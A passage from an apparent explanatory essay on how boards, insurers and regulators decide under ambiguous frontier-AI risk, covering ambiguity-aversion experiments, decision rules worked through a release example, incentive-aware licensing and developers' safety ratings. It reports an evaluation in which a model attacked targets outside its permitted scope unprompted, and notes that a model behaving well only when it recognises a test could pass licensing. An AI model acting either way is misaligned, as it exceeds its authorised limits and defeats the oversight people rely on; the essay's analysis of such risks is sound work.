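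Selling more policies does not solve this problem. With 100,000 homes, the standard deviation of total claims falls to 3% of expected claims if the rate is known, but stays at about 60% if it is not. An insurer that covers many companies using the same frontier model has a similar problem if it has misjudged the model. Cabantous and colleagues asked underwriters for premiums that left out the cost of holding capital against such losses, but experienced underwriters may have found that cost hard to ignore.

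### Why people avoid unknown probabilities

The experiments with policymakers and actuaries suggest that bad arithmetic is unlikely to be the main cause of ambiguity aversion, but they do not show what is. The remaining explanations differ on what would happen if a developer showed people how it reached its estimate.

Berger and Bosetti favour a stable preference for known probabilities as the explanation. On this account, explaining a method helps only if it leaves the reader less uncertain about the probability. Klingebiel and Zhu (2023), in *Ambiguity aversion and the degree of ambiguity*, tested how 98 students responded to partial information. They measured the known chance of winning that each student considered as good as a bet on red or black from a covered urn. Aversion is the amount by which the chances for the two colours add up to less than 100%, so 42% for each gives an aversion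 of 0.16. The average was 0.16 when the students knew nothing about an urn's mix, and 0.09 when they had seen between one and 12 sample draws from it.

So even a small sample helped on average. Forty of the students liked bets with a little ambiguity and disliked bets with more. The typical student in this group switched at around eight or nine draws. But the amount of ambiguity explained only about 2% of the variation in aversion, so it is a poor guide to how any one person will react. The students also knew that a die roll had determined each urn's contents, so they could have calculated that the chance for an unsampled urn was 50%. Some of the measured aversion may therefore have come from difficulty with compound bets.

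Chen instead suspects that people avoid the unknown urn because somebody else may know what is in it. In 16 sessions with 418 participants in Zurich, each person picked one of two symbols, such as a heart or a smiley. They could then bet on a fair coin or on which symbol most of the others had picked. Nobody, including the experimenter, knew the answer in advance. In 14 of the sessions, more people preferred to bet on a symbol than on the coin. Participants were not paid for correct bets in these sessions, but Chen got a similar result in another experiment where they were.

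This experiment removed the informed party, but it may also have changed the odds people thought they faced. Participants tended to bet on the symbol they had picked, perhaps because they expected others to think as they did. In one paid session, 60% chose the same arrow, so anyone who guessed the popular symbol had a better chance of winning than with the coin. Chen accepts that such beliefs could have outweighed slight ambiguity aversion.

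Other attempts to remove the informed party have given mixed results. Chen cites one experiment in which fellow participants filled the urn and the aversion disappeared. In another, volunteers made a box by hammering in nails without knowing its purpose. Balls then fell through the box, and most people still avoided the bet. Chen objects that the instructions described the aim as making the contents unpredictable, which may have put people off.

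The psychologists Craig Fox and Amos Tversky proposed a third account in 1995. They argued that people avoid an ambiguous bet when they feel ignorant about it compared with something they understand better or with someone better informed. Tversky and Chip Heath had earlier found that people were willing to bet on their own judgement in subjects they felt they knew well. If this account is right, showing how an estimate was elicited could help or harm, because an underwriter who can follow the explanation may feel more competent, while a board member who cannot may feel less so.

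A fourth account is that people avoid ambiguous options because they have not learned enough to form a precise belief. *Ambiguity Preferences Are Distinct from Beliefs About Risk* describes two experiments, with 53 and 298 people, in which participants learned what different colours paid by sampling them. Those whose beliefs seemed less precise were more likely to avoid ambiguous options. Differences in belief also explained apparent age differences in avoidance better than differences in preference did. If this is right, two board members with the same attitude to ambiguity could vote differently because one learned more from the report.

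One way to compare the accounts is to ask how three kinds of disclosure would affect a reader's willingness to accept a risk if their best estimate stayed the same.

| Account | Test results that narrow the range | A credible admission that the developer does not know the probability either | Forty technical pages that leave the range unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable preference | More willing | No change | No change |
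| Suspicion | Little change if the developer may still be hiding something | More willing | More willing only if they show that nothing is hidden |
| Feeling ignorant | More willing if the reader can follow them | More willing | Less willing if the reader cannot follow them |
| Imprecise beliefs | More willing if the reader absorbs them | No change, or less willing if the reader had trusted the developer's figure | No change |

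The studies of policymakers and actuaries are consistent with all four accounts. The researchers prepared the urns and decks, so participants could have suspected them of knowing the contents, and every choice was between an ambiguous bet and one that was fully explained. Berger and Bosetti therefore go further than their design allows when they conclude that the aversion to ambiguity reflects a preference.

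A developer that wants to reduce readers' caution honestly should start with results that narrow the range of plausible probabilities, because these should help at least some readers whichever explanation of their caution is right. Outside checks matter most if readers are cautious mainly because they suspect the developer is hiding something. In that case, an auditor who confirms that the developer has withheld nothing important could change a regulator's mind without adding any evidence about the model.

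### When people prefer the unknown

Some people seek ambiguity. In Paris, 12 of the 80 policymakers preferred the unknown urn. Aydogan and colleagues note that ambiguity seeking is common when an event is unlikely, and that the bets in their own study all had chances near 50%.

Previous research attributes this to people's difficulty in telling one unknown probability from another. Suppose the chance of winning a prize is between 0% and 2%, and a person reacts as if it were 5%. The bet then seems better than it is. If the event is a loss, the same mistake makes the bet seem worse than it is. The tendency that makes people seek prizes with unknown odds could therefore make them more cautious about a rare AI catastrophe.

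But people can find ambiguity about a loss comforting. Erlei and colleagues cite an online experiment by Sachs and Schnurr in which people preferred not to know how likely a privacy violation was when it involved a loss. A board member who stands to gain from approving a model might likewise prefer not to ask for a risk estimate.

The size of an outcome can also be unknown, as it often is for AI harms. Albarrán, Alonso and colleagues (2025) studied how people react to this in a laboratory experiment, withholding some of the money amounts in a lottery instead of the probabilities. Participants were averse to ordinary risk but tended to be optimistic about the missing amounts. People may not be as optimistic about unknown damage, since a surprise is much easier to welcome in a lottery.

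In a shopping experiment by Erlei and colleagues, people were less willing to use an AI when the risk of a data leak was given as 10% to 50% instead of a known 30%. The same range didn't deter them when the risk was a random surcharge. Ambiguity aversion alone can't explain this difference, because the ambiguity was the same in both cases.

Erlei and colleagues suggest that the range made people pessimistic about the probability, and that fear of betrayal did the rest. The AI's basket was worth 15 coins more than the standard one, and a leak cost 30. If p is the probability a person has in mind and c is how much they dislike the prospect of a leak, measured in coins, they should use the AI when

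c < 15 − 30p

At 30%, a person would refuse the AI only if their dislike was worth 6 coins or more. At 40% the threshold is 3 coins, and at 50% any dislike would be enough to make them refuse. Someone with a dislike worth 4 coins would therefore use the AI when told "30%" but might refuse when told "10% to 50%", even with no aversion to ambiguity itself.

Participants whose data had leaked in the first round were much more likely than the others to use the AI in the second. Erlei and colleagues suggest habituation or resignation. A simpler explanation is that only people who had chosen the AI could suffer a leak, so everyone in that group had already been willing to use it.

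If the betrayal explanation is right, people may react more strongly to ambiguity about a product a company chose to release than to ambiguity about the weather. Premiums for floods would then understate how strongly customers, and perhaps politicians, react to an uncertain AI risk.

### From urns and floods to AI harms

Expertise does not remove ambiguity aversion, and this result is the most likely to carry over to frontier AI. Actuaries showed the aversion even when making simple bets, where they had every chance to reason well. Safety claims are harder to interpret than simple bets, and their readers have less practice with them than actuaries have with probabilities.

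The size of the effect is much less likely to carry over. The urns and decks involved even chances, and the insurers' estimates differed only by a factor of four. In the first section's invented example, a $10 billion loss might happen once in a thousand years or once in fifty, a factor of twenty. The geometric mean of the two rates gives an expected loss of about $45 million a year, and the plain average gives $105 million. If the higher estimate is k times the lower one, the ratio between the two methods is

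plain average ÷ geometric mean = (√k + 1/√k) / 2

The ratio is 1.25 when k is 4 and about 2.3 when k is 20. With estimates this far apart, two insurers with the same attitude to ambiguity could quote very different premiums just because they average the estimates differently.

The policymakers, actuaries and insurers also knew every possible outcome and what it was worth, so these experiments did not test how people react to deep ambiguity, in which nobody can list all the harms.

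Another difference is that the policymakers in Paris were betting for their own prize, whereas a regulator decides for the public and may be blamed if a model it allowed causes a disaster. The risk of blame could make officials more cautious than the policymakers were in the urn bets, or it could make them follow whatever procedure is easiest to defend. Boards also decide as groups, and one confident member may sway the others.

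Cabantous and colleagues asked insurers to name a price, but an insurer who finds a risk too ambiguous can also refuse to cover it, as some have begun to do with AI. The experiment does not show how wide the range would have to be before an insurer refused.

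## Choosing a decision rule when the probability stays uncertain

Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing when the evidence leaves a range of probabilities, and two boards with the same evidence can reach different decisions by following different rules. Most people dislike ambiguity, but that fact is not enough to determine how a board should vote.

Suppose a developer's board must decide, after a clean test result, whether to release a model to everyone, restrict it to vetted customers, or delay. The probability p that the model has a dangerous property is between 1.2% and 8.6%, because nobody knows whether the assessment's detection rate was nearer 0.9 or 0.2. The values of the outcomes are invented, and their units already reflect how much the board cares about each outcome.

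| Option | Expected value | If p is 1.2% | If p is 8.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 10 − 200p | 7.6 | −7.2 |
| Restricted release | 6 − 50p | 5.4 | 1.7 |
| Delay | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Full release brings a gain of 10, with a loss of 200 if the model has the property. Restricting the model reduces the gain to 6 and the loss to 50. If p is the probability that the model has the property, the two kinds of release are worth the same when 10 − 200p = 6 − 50p, which gives p = 4/150, or about 2.7%. Full release is best below 2.7%, restricted release between 2.7% and 12%, and delay above 12%. The break-even point between full and restricted release lies inside the range for p, so the evidence alone does not settle the choice.

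### Five rules applied to the same release

In the formulas below, V(a, p) is the value of option a when the probability is p.

A board that uses expected utility gives each possible probability a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and picks the option with the highest weighted average:

w₁V(a, p₁) + w₂V(a, p₂) + … + wₙV(a, pₙ)

If the board puts 90% of the weight on the low end of the range and 10% on the high end, full release is worth 0.9 × 7.6 + 0.1 × (−7.2) = 6.12 and restricted release is worth 5.03. The board therefore releases the model fully, as it would if it knew that p was 1.94%, the weighted average of the two ends.

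Under maxmin expected utility, for which Gilboa and Schmeidler supplied the axioms in 1989, the board judges each option by its worst case and picks the option whose worst case is best:

min V(a, p), over every p in the range

The worst cases are −7.2 for full release, 1.7 for restricted release and 0 for delay, so the board restricts the model.

Alpha-maxmin is a compromise between the worst case and the best case. The board chooses a number α between 0 and 1 and ranks options by

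α × min V(a, p) + (1 − α) × max V(a, p)

Full release scores 7.6 − 14.8α and restricted release scores 5.4 − 3.7α. The board switches to restricted release once α exceeds 2.2/11.1, or about 0.2.

The same switch happens under expected utility once the high end of the range gets about 20% of the weight, because both kinds of release do worst when p is high. The two rules differ when the options do worst at opposite ends of the range. If nothing is known about Ellsberg's urn B, the worst case for a bet on either red or black is an urn with no balls of that color. With α at 0.6, either bet on a $100 prize is worth 0.6 × $0 + 0.4 × $100 = $40, while a bet on urn A is worth $50. The person therefore prefers urn A for both colors, a pattern that expected utility can't produce with any single set of weights.

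The smooth ambiguity model comes from Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*. The board assigns weights, as under expected utility, but passes each expected value through a curve φ before averaging:

w₁φ(V(a, p₁)) + w₂φ(V(a, p₂)) + … + wₙφ(V(a, pₙ))

If φ is a straight line, this is the same as expected utility. If φ flattens as values rise, a bad expected value lowers the total by more than an equally large good one raises it, and the board is ambiguity averse. With φ(x) = −exp(−0.1x) and the same weights of 90% and 10%, full release scores −0.626 and restricted release −0.609. These are the scores of guaranteed values of 4.68 and 4.96, so the board narrowly prefers restricted release.

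Under minimax regret, the board asks how much worse each option could turn out than the best option for the true probability, and picks the one with the smallest such shortfall:

max [V(best option at p, p) − V(a, p)], over every p in the range

If p is 1.2%, restricted release yields 5.4 and the best option yields 7.6, a regret of 2.2. If p is 8.6%, full release yields −7.2 and the best option yields 1.7, a regret of 8.9. These are the largest regrets for restricted and full release, and the largest for delay is 7.6. A board that wants to minimize its largest regret therefore picks restricted release.

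| Rule | Full release | Restricted release | Delay | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, weights 90% and 10% | 6.12 | 5.03 | 0 | Full |
| Maxmin | −7.2 | 1.7 | 0 | Restricted |
| Alpha-maxmin, α = 0.5 | 0.2 | 3.55 | 0 | Restricted |
| Smooth ambiguity, as a certain value | 4.68 | 4.96 | 0 | Restricted |
| Minimax regret (lower is better) | 8.9 | 2.2 | 7.6 | Restricted |

### When disclosure changes the choice

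Suppose the developer's staff now plant known problems in some models and show the board that the detection rate is between 0.7 and 0.9. The range for p narrows to between 1.2% and 3.4%, which still includes the break-even point. If they instead show that the rate is between 0.8 and 0.9, the range for p is 1.2% to 2.3%, which is below the break-even point.

| Rule | p from 1.2% to 8.6% | p from 1.2% to 3.4% | p from 1.2% to 2.3% |
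|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, 90% and 10% | Full | Full | Full |
| Smooth ambiguity, 90% and 10% | Restricted | Full | Full |
| Minimax regret | Restricted | Full | Full |
| Alpha-maxmin | Restricted if α is above about 0.2 | Restricted if α is above about 0.67 | Full |
| Maxmin | Restricted | Restricted | Full |

Full release is better at every probability in the narrowest range, so the board members no longer have to agree on a decision rule. A board should first check whether one option is best at both ends of its range. If so, and if the values are linear in p, as they are here, that option is best everywhere in between.

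Disclosure can also settle the choice in favour of restriction. If the detection rate turned out to be between 0.2 and 0.3, p would be at least 7.6%, and even a board that had favoured full release would restrict the model. So a developer that wants a full release has reason to measure its detection rate only if it expects a good result.

The value of information also depends on the decision rule. Suppose the board could learn, before deciding, whether the detection rate was 0.9 or 0.2. Under expected utility with weights of 90% and 10%, it would still release fully if the rate was 0.9. If the rate was 0.2, it would restrict the model and get 1.7 instead of −7.2, an improvement of 8.9. With a 10% chance of that improvement, the information is worth up to 0.89. In the smooth model it is worth about 1.87, since it removes the ambiguity the board dislikes.

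Under maxmin, learning p is worth nothing. The worst case is 1.7 without the information and still 1.7 with it, because the board might learn that p is 8.6% and get 1.7 from restricted release. A maxmin board would therefore refuse to pay even a small fee for information that could raise its result from 5.4 to 7.6. Many people would count this against the rule, especially since its purpose is to deal with missing information.

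### Whether a board should always assign weights

The Bayesian view is that a rational person can always put a probability on an uncertain event and should then maximize expected utility. Its strongest support is Savage's proof that anyone whose choices satisfy his axioms behaves as if they had a single probability for each event. On this view, a board that refuses to assign weights to 1.2% and 8.6% still makes a judgement about them. If it restricts the model, it acts as though 8.6% had more than about 20% of the weight.

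Gilboa and Marinacci (2011), in *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, reply that the axioms require people to have a probability but don't determine which one. They entered the medical details of one imaginary man into five websites that calculate the risk of heart disease, and got ten-year risks from 25% to 53%. Even though heart disease has extensive records, it is unclear which site he should believe or how he should average their estimates. If he had good reasons for his weights, other people should accept them too. Without such reasons, the weights are arbitrary, and Gilboa and Marinacci think it more rational to admit ignorance than to base an important decision on them.

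Treating all possibilities as equally likely usually doesn't solve the problem either. It works for an urn of red and black balls about which nobody knows anything else, because the colors are interchangeable, but having a dangerous property and lacking it are not. Gilboa and Marinacci argue that in most real problems people know too much to treat the possibilities alike but too little to arrive at one probability.

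This is a good objection to claiming that p is exactly 1.94%. It matters less to a board that only has to decide whether to give the high end more or less than 20% of the weight. A member who thinks a detection rate of 0.2 is very unlikely, perhaps because the auditors found most of the problems planted in similar models, can vote for full release without defending an exact figure. The decision is harder near the threshold, because a member who gives the high end 15% and one who gives it 25% might both call it "fairly unlikely" but would vote differently.

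Many people feel that an ambiguous option must also be a riskier one. Whelan (2025), in *Ambiguity and the Variance of Gambles*, shows that this is wrong for a single gamble with two possible outcomes, if risk means variance. Let P be the unknown probability and μ its weighted average. The variance of the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if not, has two parts, one from chance at each possible probability and one from not knowing which probability is right:

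average of P(1 − P) + variance of P = μ(1 − μ)

Uncertainty about P does not change the total variance. With the board's weights, chance contributes 0.01853 and not knowing P contributes 0.00049, for a total of 0.01902. A model with a known 1.94% chance of having the property has the same total variance. The totals match because chance adds less variance at more extreme probabilities, such as 1.2%, and this offsets the variance from not knowing P.

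Whelan concludes that a rational concern about variance cannot explain why people avoid Ellsberg's unknown urn, and that some of what researchers call ambiguity aversion may be a mistake about variance. The argument is strong against a board member who says "we don't know the probability, so the risk must be higher". It doesn't work against someone who rejects the weights, because μ is undefined without them. It also doesn't apply when the size of the loss is unknown, because uncertainty about an average loss usually raises the variance.

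The result also does not hold for a regulator that approves many models after similar audits. A mistake about the rate affects every case at once, as it does for the insurer's 1,000 homes, so doubt about p raises the variance of the total.

### Objections to planning for the worst case

A board might choose maxmin because it has no defensible weights and may face a loss it could not recover from. With this rule, it knows the least it can expect from each option, as long as the true probability is in the range.

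But a maxmin decision depends only on where someone set the upper end of the range. In the release example, a maxmin board releases fully if the upper end is below 2.7%, restricts the model if it is between 2.7% and 12%, and delays if it is above 12%. The example's upper end of 8.6% came from a detection rate of 0.2 and an initial 10% probability that the model had the property. If someone persuades the board that the initial probability might have been 15%, the upper end rises to about 12.9% and the board delays, even if every member thinks 15% very unlikely. An opponent can therefore delay the release with one extreme assumption that the board can't rule out, and a developer gains by getting such assumptions excluded.

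Klibanoff and colleagues add that the range in a maxmin calculation can mix what people believe with how cautious they are. If one regulator uses 1% to 5% and another uses 1% to 10%, an observer cannot tell whether the second knows less or is more cautious. New evidence might change the second regulator's mind if it knows less, but not if it is simply more cautious. One can treat the range as containing only beliefs, but then every maxmin user has the same extreme attitude and looks only at the worst case.

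Maxmin can also make a board abandon its own plans. In the behaviour test used earlier to illustrate dilation, the board starts with a single estimate of 10% and ends with a range of 6.9% to 12.9% after a pass or 0% to 18.2% after a failure. At 10%, restricted release is worth 1, so a maxmin board prefers it to delay. The worst-case value of restricted release is about −0.45 after a pass and about −3.1 after a failure. The board therefore delays in both cases, although before the test it would have chosen restricted release whatever the result. If it foresees this, it will give up as much as 1 unit of value to avoid seeing the result.

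Al-Najjar and Weinstein, in *The ambiguity aversion literature*, argue that such behavior, which includes refusing information and reacting to irrelevant sunk costs, is a reason to reject the idea that ambiguity aversion is rational. Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, answers that the behavior reflects trade-offs that arise naturally when probabilities are ambiguous. That is plausible for the board in the example, because if it knows that it will abandon a good plan after seeing a confusing result, avoiding the result is a sensible precaution. Hill (2020) goes further and argues that economists have misstated the requirement of consistency over time. On his account, a better statement removes the conflict with ambiguity aversion, and with it an objection to using these rules in public policy.

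A partial technical remedy is to widen the range at the start so that it already allows for the worst result at each later stage. In the example, the board would have to replace its estimate of 10% with a range of about 5.0% to 14.4%. It would then delay from the beginning and never change its mind, but only by setting aside something it knew. The remedy also works only if the board knows in advance what it will learn and when. Committing in writing to a plan before the test seems better, provided the board can be held to it.

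### Objections to the intermediate rules

Alpha-maxmin avoids the extreme pessimism of maxmin, but there is no obvious way to choose α. The rule also doesn't use evidence about which end of the range is more likely. A board that sets α at 0.5 restricts the model whether the high end has a 10% or a 60% chance of being right.

Bardier, Dong-Xuan and Nguyen (2024), in *Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst*, give a reason to consider both the best and the worst case. Under their rule, a person prefers one option to another only if it is at least as good in both its best case and its worst case. Full release has a better best case (7.6 against 5.4) but a worse worst case, so the rule does not rank the two releases. Someone who has to choose anyway must complete the ranking, and under certain further assumptions about consistent choice, the only way to do so is alpha-maxmin with a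 fixed α. The value of α then decides the cases that the rule leaves open, but the board still has to choose that value.

The economist Truman Bewley proposed a stricter rule, which ranks one option above another only if it is better at every probability in the range. When no option beats all the others, one suggestion is to keep the status quo until something is better at every probability. In the release example, a board that has not yet released the model would move from delay to restricted release, which is better than delay throughout the range, and stop there. A board that had already released the model fully would leave it available, even though both boards have the same evidence and values and differ only in where they started. This may describe how organizations behave, but Gilboa and Marinacci note that many people consider it less than rational. It should also concern regulators,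 because a company that releases first can make its own decision the default.

The smooth model's main advantage over maxmin is that it separates the board's beliefs, which are represented by the weights, from its attitude to being unsure, which is represented by the shape of φ. Klibanoff and colleagues give the example of a manager who hears different probabilities from several experts and has some idea of how credible each one is. The manager might put a 20% chance on one expert being the best informed, but consider that figure far less solid than a 20% chance in a lottery, and so want to act more cautiously on it.

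The drawback is that the board has to supply both the weights and the curve. With the parameter in φ set to 0.1, an even split between an expected value of 10 and an expected value of 0 is worth a guaranteed 3.8, whereas an ambiguity-neutral board would value it at 5. A board could judge whether 3.8 seems right. But in the release example, full release becomes the best choice again if the parameter falls below about 0.084, and few boards could tell an attitude of 0.1 from one of 0.084. As this parameter grows without limit, the results approach those of maxmin.

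Minimax regret suits people who expect others to judge their decision afterwards against what they could have done. Like maxmin, it needs no weights. In the release example, it means comparing the midpoint of the range with the break-even point. The midpoint is 4.9% for the original range, which leads to restricted release, and 2.3% for the range from 1.2% to 3.4%, which leads to full release.

The weakness of minimax regret is that an option nobody would choose can change the decision. Suppose the developer could also publish the model's weights, which would be worth 21 − 480p because the gain and the possible loss are both much larger. The new option's largest regret is about 22, so the board rejects it. But if p is 1.2%, publishing would be worth 15.2, which raises the regret from restricted release from 2.2 to 9.8. The largest regret from full release is still 8.9, so the board now picks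 full release over restricted release, although neither option has changed. A developer who wants full release could therefore get it approved by adding a reckless proposal to the agenda.

All five rules use stated losses as well as a range of probabilities, and the losses may be harder to defend. If the possible harm from both kinds of release doubled, the break-even point would fall to about 1.3%. A board that maximized expected utility with weights of 90% and 10% would then restrict the model too, and learning that the detection rate was 0.8 to 0.9 would no longer be enough to decide. For frontier AI, where Carpenter and colleagues doubt that anyone can list the harms, a board could easily spend too much time on the choice of rule and too little on the figure of 200.

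### Rules for developers who know more than the regulator

So far the board's choice has had no effect on p. A regulator's rule can affect it, because developers know more about their models than the regulator does and can adapt to whatever test it sets. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) ask when a regulator can write rules under which developers choose to enter the market if and only if their models are compliant.

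The regulator in their model sees only test results, not the model's weights or training data. It charges a fee C to enter the market and offers a menu of licences. Each licence sets the most a developer may earn for each possible set of test results, up to a limit R. Developers know how their own models tend to perform, so they can work out what each licence is worth to them on average before paying the fee. The menu has to meet two conditions:

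- a developer whose model does not comply cannot expect to earn more than C from any licence
- a developer whose model complies can expect to earn more than C from at least one

In the simplest case, a developer pays a fee C to have a model tested and receives a licence worth R if it passes. Developers of bad models stay away only if their chance of passing is at most C/R. With a fee of $10 million and a market worth $1 billion, that chance has to be 1% or less. If the test wrongly approved 5% of bad models, a common error rate in statistics, their developers would receive an average of $50 million for each $10 million fee, and could keep submitting bad models until one passed. A stricter test may also deter developers of good models, who will stay away if their chance of passing is below C/R.

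Singh and colleagues prove that a menu meeting both conditions exists only if the set of non-compliant patterns of test results is a credal set, meaning a set of probability distributions that includes its own boundary and every mixture of its members. So if two models fail the requirement, a service that switches between them at random must also fail.

A hypothetical example shows why mixtures matter. A regulator requires a service to refuse more than 85% of dangerous biology requests and more than 85% of dangerous cybersecurity requests.

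| Service | Biology requests refused | Cybersecurity requests refused | Meets the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 99% | 81% | No |
| Model B | 81% | 99% | No |
| A or B at random for each request | 90% | 90% | Yes |

The developer now complies without improving either model. This could do harm if attackers can tell which model has answered, because they will look for the weaker one. If they cannot tell, the service refuses them as often as a single model scoring 90% on both tests would.

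Checklists of several requirements usually have this problem, even if each requirement would be enforceable alone. The regulator can treat every mixture of failing models as a failure, which in the example means the two refusal rates must average more than 92.5%. This stops developers from passing by mixing failing models, but it also fails an honest developer whose single model refuses 90% of requests in both fields and meets the original requirement. Alternatively, the regulator can set a requirement on a weighted average of the two rates, which is enforceable but allows a high score in one field to make up for a low score in the other.

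The most practical version of the scheme works like a series of bets. The licence starts at the value of the fee and changes after each test:

licence value = min{C × [1 + λ(h₁ − τ)] × … × [1 + λ(hₙ − τ)], R}

Each h is 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one, τ is the required rate of safe answers, and λ is how much the developer bets. With a fee of 15, a limit of 250, a required rate of 90% and a λ of 1, each safe answer multiplies the licence value by 1.1 and each unsafe one multiplies it by 0.1. A model that is safe exactly 90% of the time leaves the value unchanged on average, since 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. Thirty safe answers in a row are enough to reach the limit. A model that is safe 99% of the time has a 74% chance of giving them, while the 90% model has a 4% chance. The regulator does not need to know which kind of model it is assessing, because only a developer confident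 in its model has a reason to bet.

Singh and colleagues tested their scheme on simulated data and an image classifier, not on frontier models. The classifier had to tell landbirds from waterbirds without relying on the background. With a fee of 15 and a limit of 250, the licence for a model trained to resist the background cue grew to the limit, while an ordinary model's licence never recovered the fee. In a simulated fairness test with an imperfect measure of bias, the scheme was stricter than intended. The rule allowed a gap of up to 0.6 between two groups, but developers with a gap of 0.5 stayed out, while those with a gap of 0.45 entered.

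Worst-case reasoning is easier to defend here than it was for the board, because a developer will look for whichever non-compliant model earns the most, whereas chance determined whether the board's model was dangerous. The first condition therefore has to hold for every non-compliant model, including ones the regulator considers unlikely.

The guarantees also depend on developers behaving as the theory assumes. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that real companies may be averse to risk, reason poorly or coordinate, and that large fees could favour the biggest firms. A further problem for frontier models is that the licence rewards safe answers during the tests, so a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would earn its developer the full licence.

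## How developers, insurers and governments have acted on uncertain AI risk

Developers, insurers and governments have all had to make decisions about frontier models whose danger nobody had measured well, and they rarely say what rule they follow. Developers have usually added safeguards and released the model. Many insurers have obtained the right to exclude AI losses but have so far made little use of it. The European Commission has asked AI companies for more information.

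### Safeguards against dangers that nobody can rule out

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which guard against theft of the model's weights and use of the model for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company's policy required ASL-3 for models above a certain capability threshold. Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 was above it, but applied the protections as a precaution because it could no longer rule out the need for them. Opus 4 had done clearly better on the key tests than Claude Sonnet 3.7, which did not need the protections.

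Anthropic's policy lets it apply a stricter standard before it is sure a model needs one. According to *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company would keep testing Opus 4 and might relax the protections if the model proved to be below the threshold. It also kept the restrictions on use narrow, targeting extended help with building a weapon beyond what someone could do without a language model.

*Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, as saying that someone could try to make something like COVID or a more dangerous flu, and that the company's modelling suggested "this might be possible". The post also complains that Anthropic ruled out the need for the next safety level, ASL-4, without having publicly defined it. Anthropic's defenders replied that the policy did specify the thresholds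 for ASL-4. Outsiders could read those thresholds, but they could not repeat the tests behind Anthropic's decision.

The rule resembles maxmin because the decision depends on the upper end of the probability range. Suppose safeguards cause a loss of 1 unit, through lost sales and wrongly refused questions, and would prevent a loss of 100 if the model is dangerous. They are worth having when the probability of danger is above 1%. A company whose range runs from 0.1% to 5% cannot rule out a probability above 1%, so it applies them. A company with the same range that maximized expected utility, putting 95% of the weight on 0.1% and the rest on 5%, would use an average of about 0.3% and leave them out.

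Nobody can rule out a danger completely, so the rule needs a cut-off below which a danger no longer counts. A developer that doesn't state its cut-off can set it to suit the decision it prefers. The rule is still easier to defend for safeguards than for a ban, since a company can later remove a filter that proves unnecessary.

OpenAI reasoned the same way two months later. Its *ChatGPT agent system card* treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can use websites and run commands, as "High" in biology and chemistry. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model met the threshold for that rating, which is that it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025) describes the safeguards, which include refusing suspicious requests and flagging others for expert review. It also quotes a post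 on X in which OpenAI's Boaz Barak wrote that releasing the model without the safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible".

NTI's *Risky Business*, from a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence. An outside review of the system card, *ChatGPT Agent*, was less approving. It found the new model did about as well on OpenAI's tests as earlier models such as o3, which OpenAI had described only as "on the cusp" of giving novices such help. OpenAI may have been too lax about o3 or extra cautious about its successor. The agent's ability to run commands might also make it more useful to an attacker than its scores suggest. The review added that if OpenAI claimed its security controls were adequate, the claim would be "basically unfalsifiable from the outside".

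OpenAI's *GPT-5*, the document released with the model in August 2025, gives the reasoning version the same "High" rating in almost the same words. A reader who sees "High" for several models in a row knows which safeguards apply to them, but not whether the company has learned anything new about the danger.

Anthropic faced a similar problem with its threshold for automated research. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It had already committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so it was doing some of what the threshold would require without concluding that a model had reached it.

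### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomised trial, provides the best later evidence on the biology ratings. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a series of tasks modelled on the steps for producing a virus from genetic material. One group could use the internet and mid-2025 AI models, and the other only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

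Those percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −10 to +7 percentage points, so AI could have halved the success rate or doubled it. A trial would need about 320 people per group, roughly four times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant. The researchers estimated that, across the tasks, AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

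The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, since about 95% of the AI group failed. That counts against the strongest reading of "High". The trial doesn't show how much the models would help a trained biologist, or a novice who had a year to practise. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models.

The trial also does not show that the 2025 precautions were a mistake. Neither company had the results when it decided, and the upper end of the interval still allows a doubling. But a board can use the trial to lower its estimate for models of that generation, and a regulator can ask for a larger trial with current models.

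The absence of an attack is even harder to interpret. If nobody uses a guarded model to make a biological weapon, the safeguards may have worked or the model may never have been dangerous. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* counts ASL-3 as a success on narrower grounds, because the standard pushed the company to develop better classifiers and proved feasible to implement. Yet the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's biological screening opened in May 2025, the month ASL-3 began, so the protections the company judged a success were weaker than it thought.

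### GPT-6 Astra's "Critical" rating

On 7 August 2026, Reuters reported, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra would reach "Critical" in cybersecurity, the top level in its framework. It paused internal work on the model that did not meet stronger controls. A Critical rating matters before release because the framework requires safeguards while such a model is being developed, but requires them for a "High" model only by deployment. A firm rating followed less than a month after OpenAI's statement.

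On 1 September OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" in cybersecurity, a level none of its earlier models had reached. Two days later it began releasing the model to a limited set of organizations. The version for the general public refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full abilities.

At the time, outsiders had little evidence beyond OpenAI's own account. On 28 September, according to The Next Web, the UK AI Security Institute published results from a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. In a simulation, Astra attacked targets outside its permitted scope, without being asked, by tampering with software they relied on. It completed this attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

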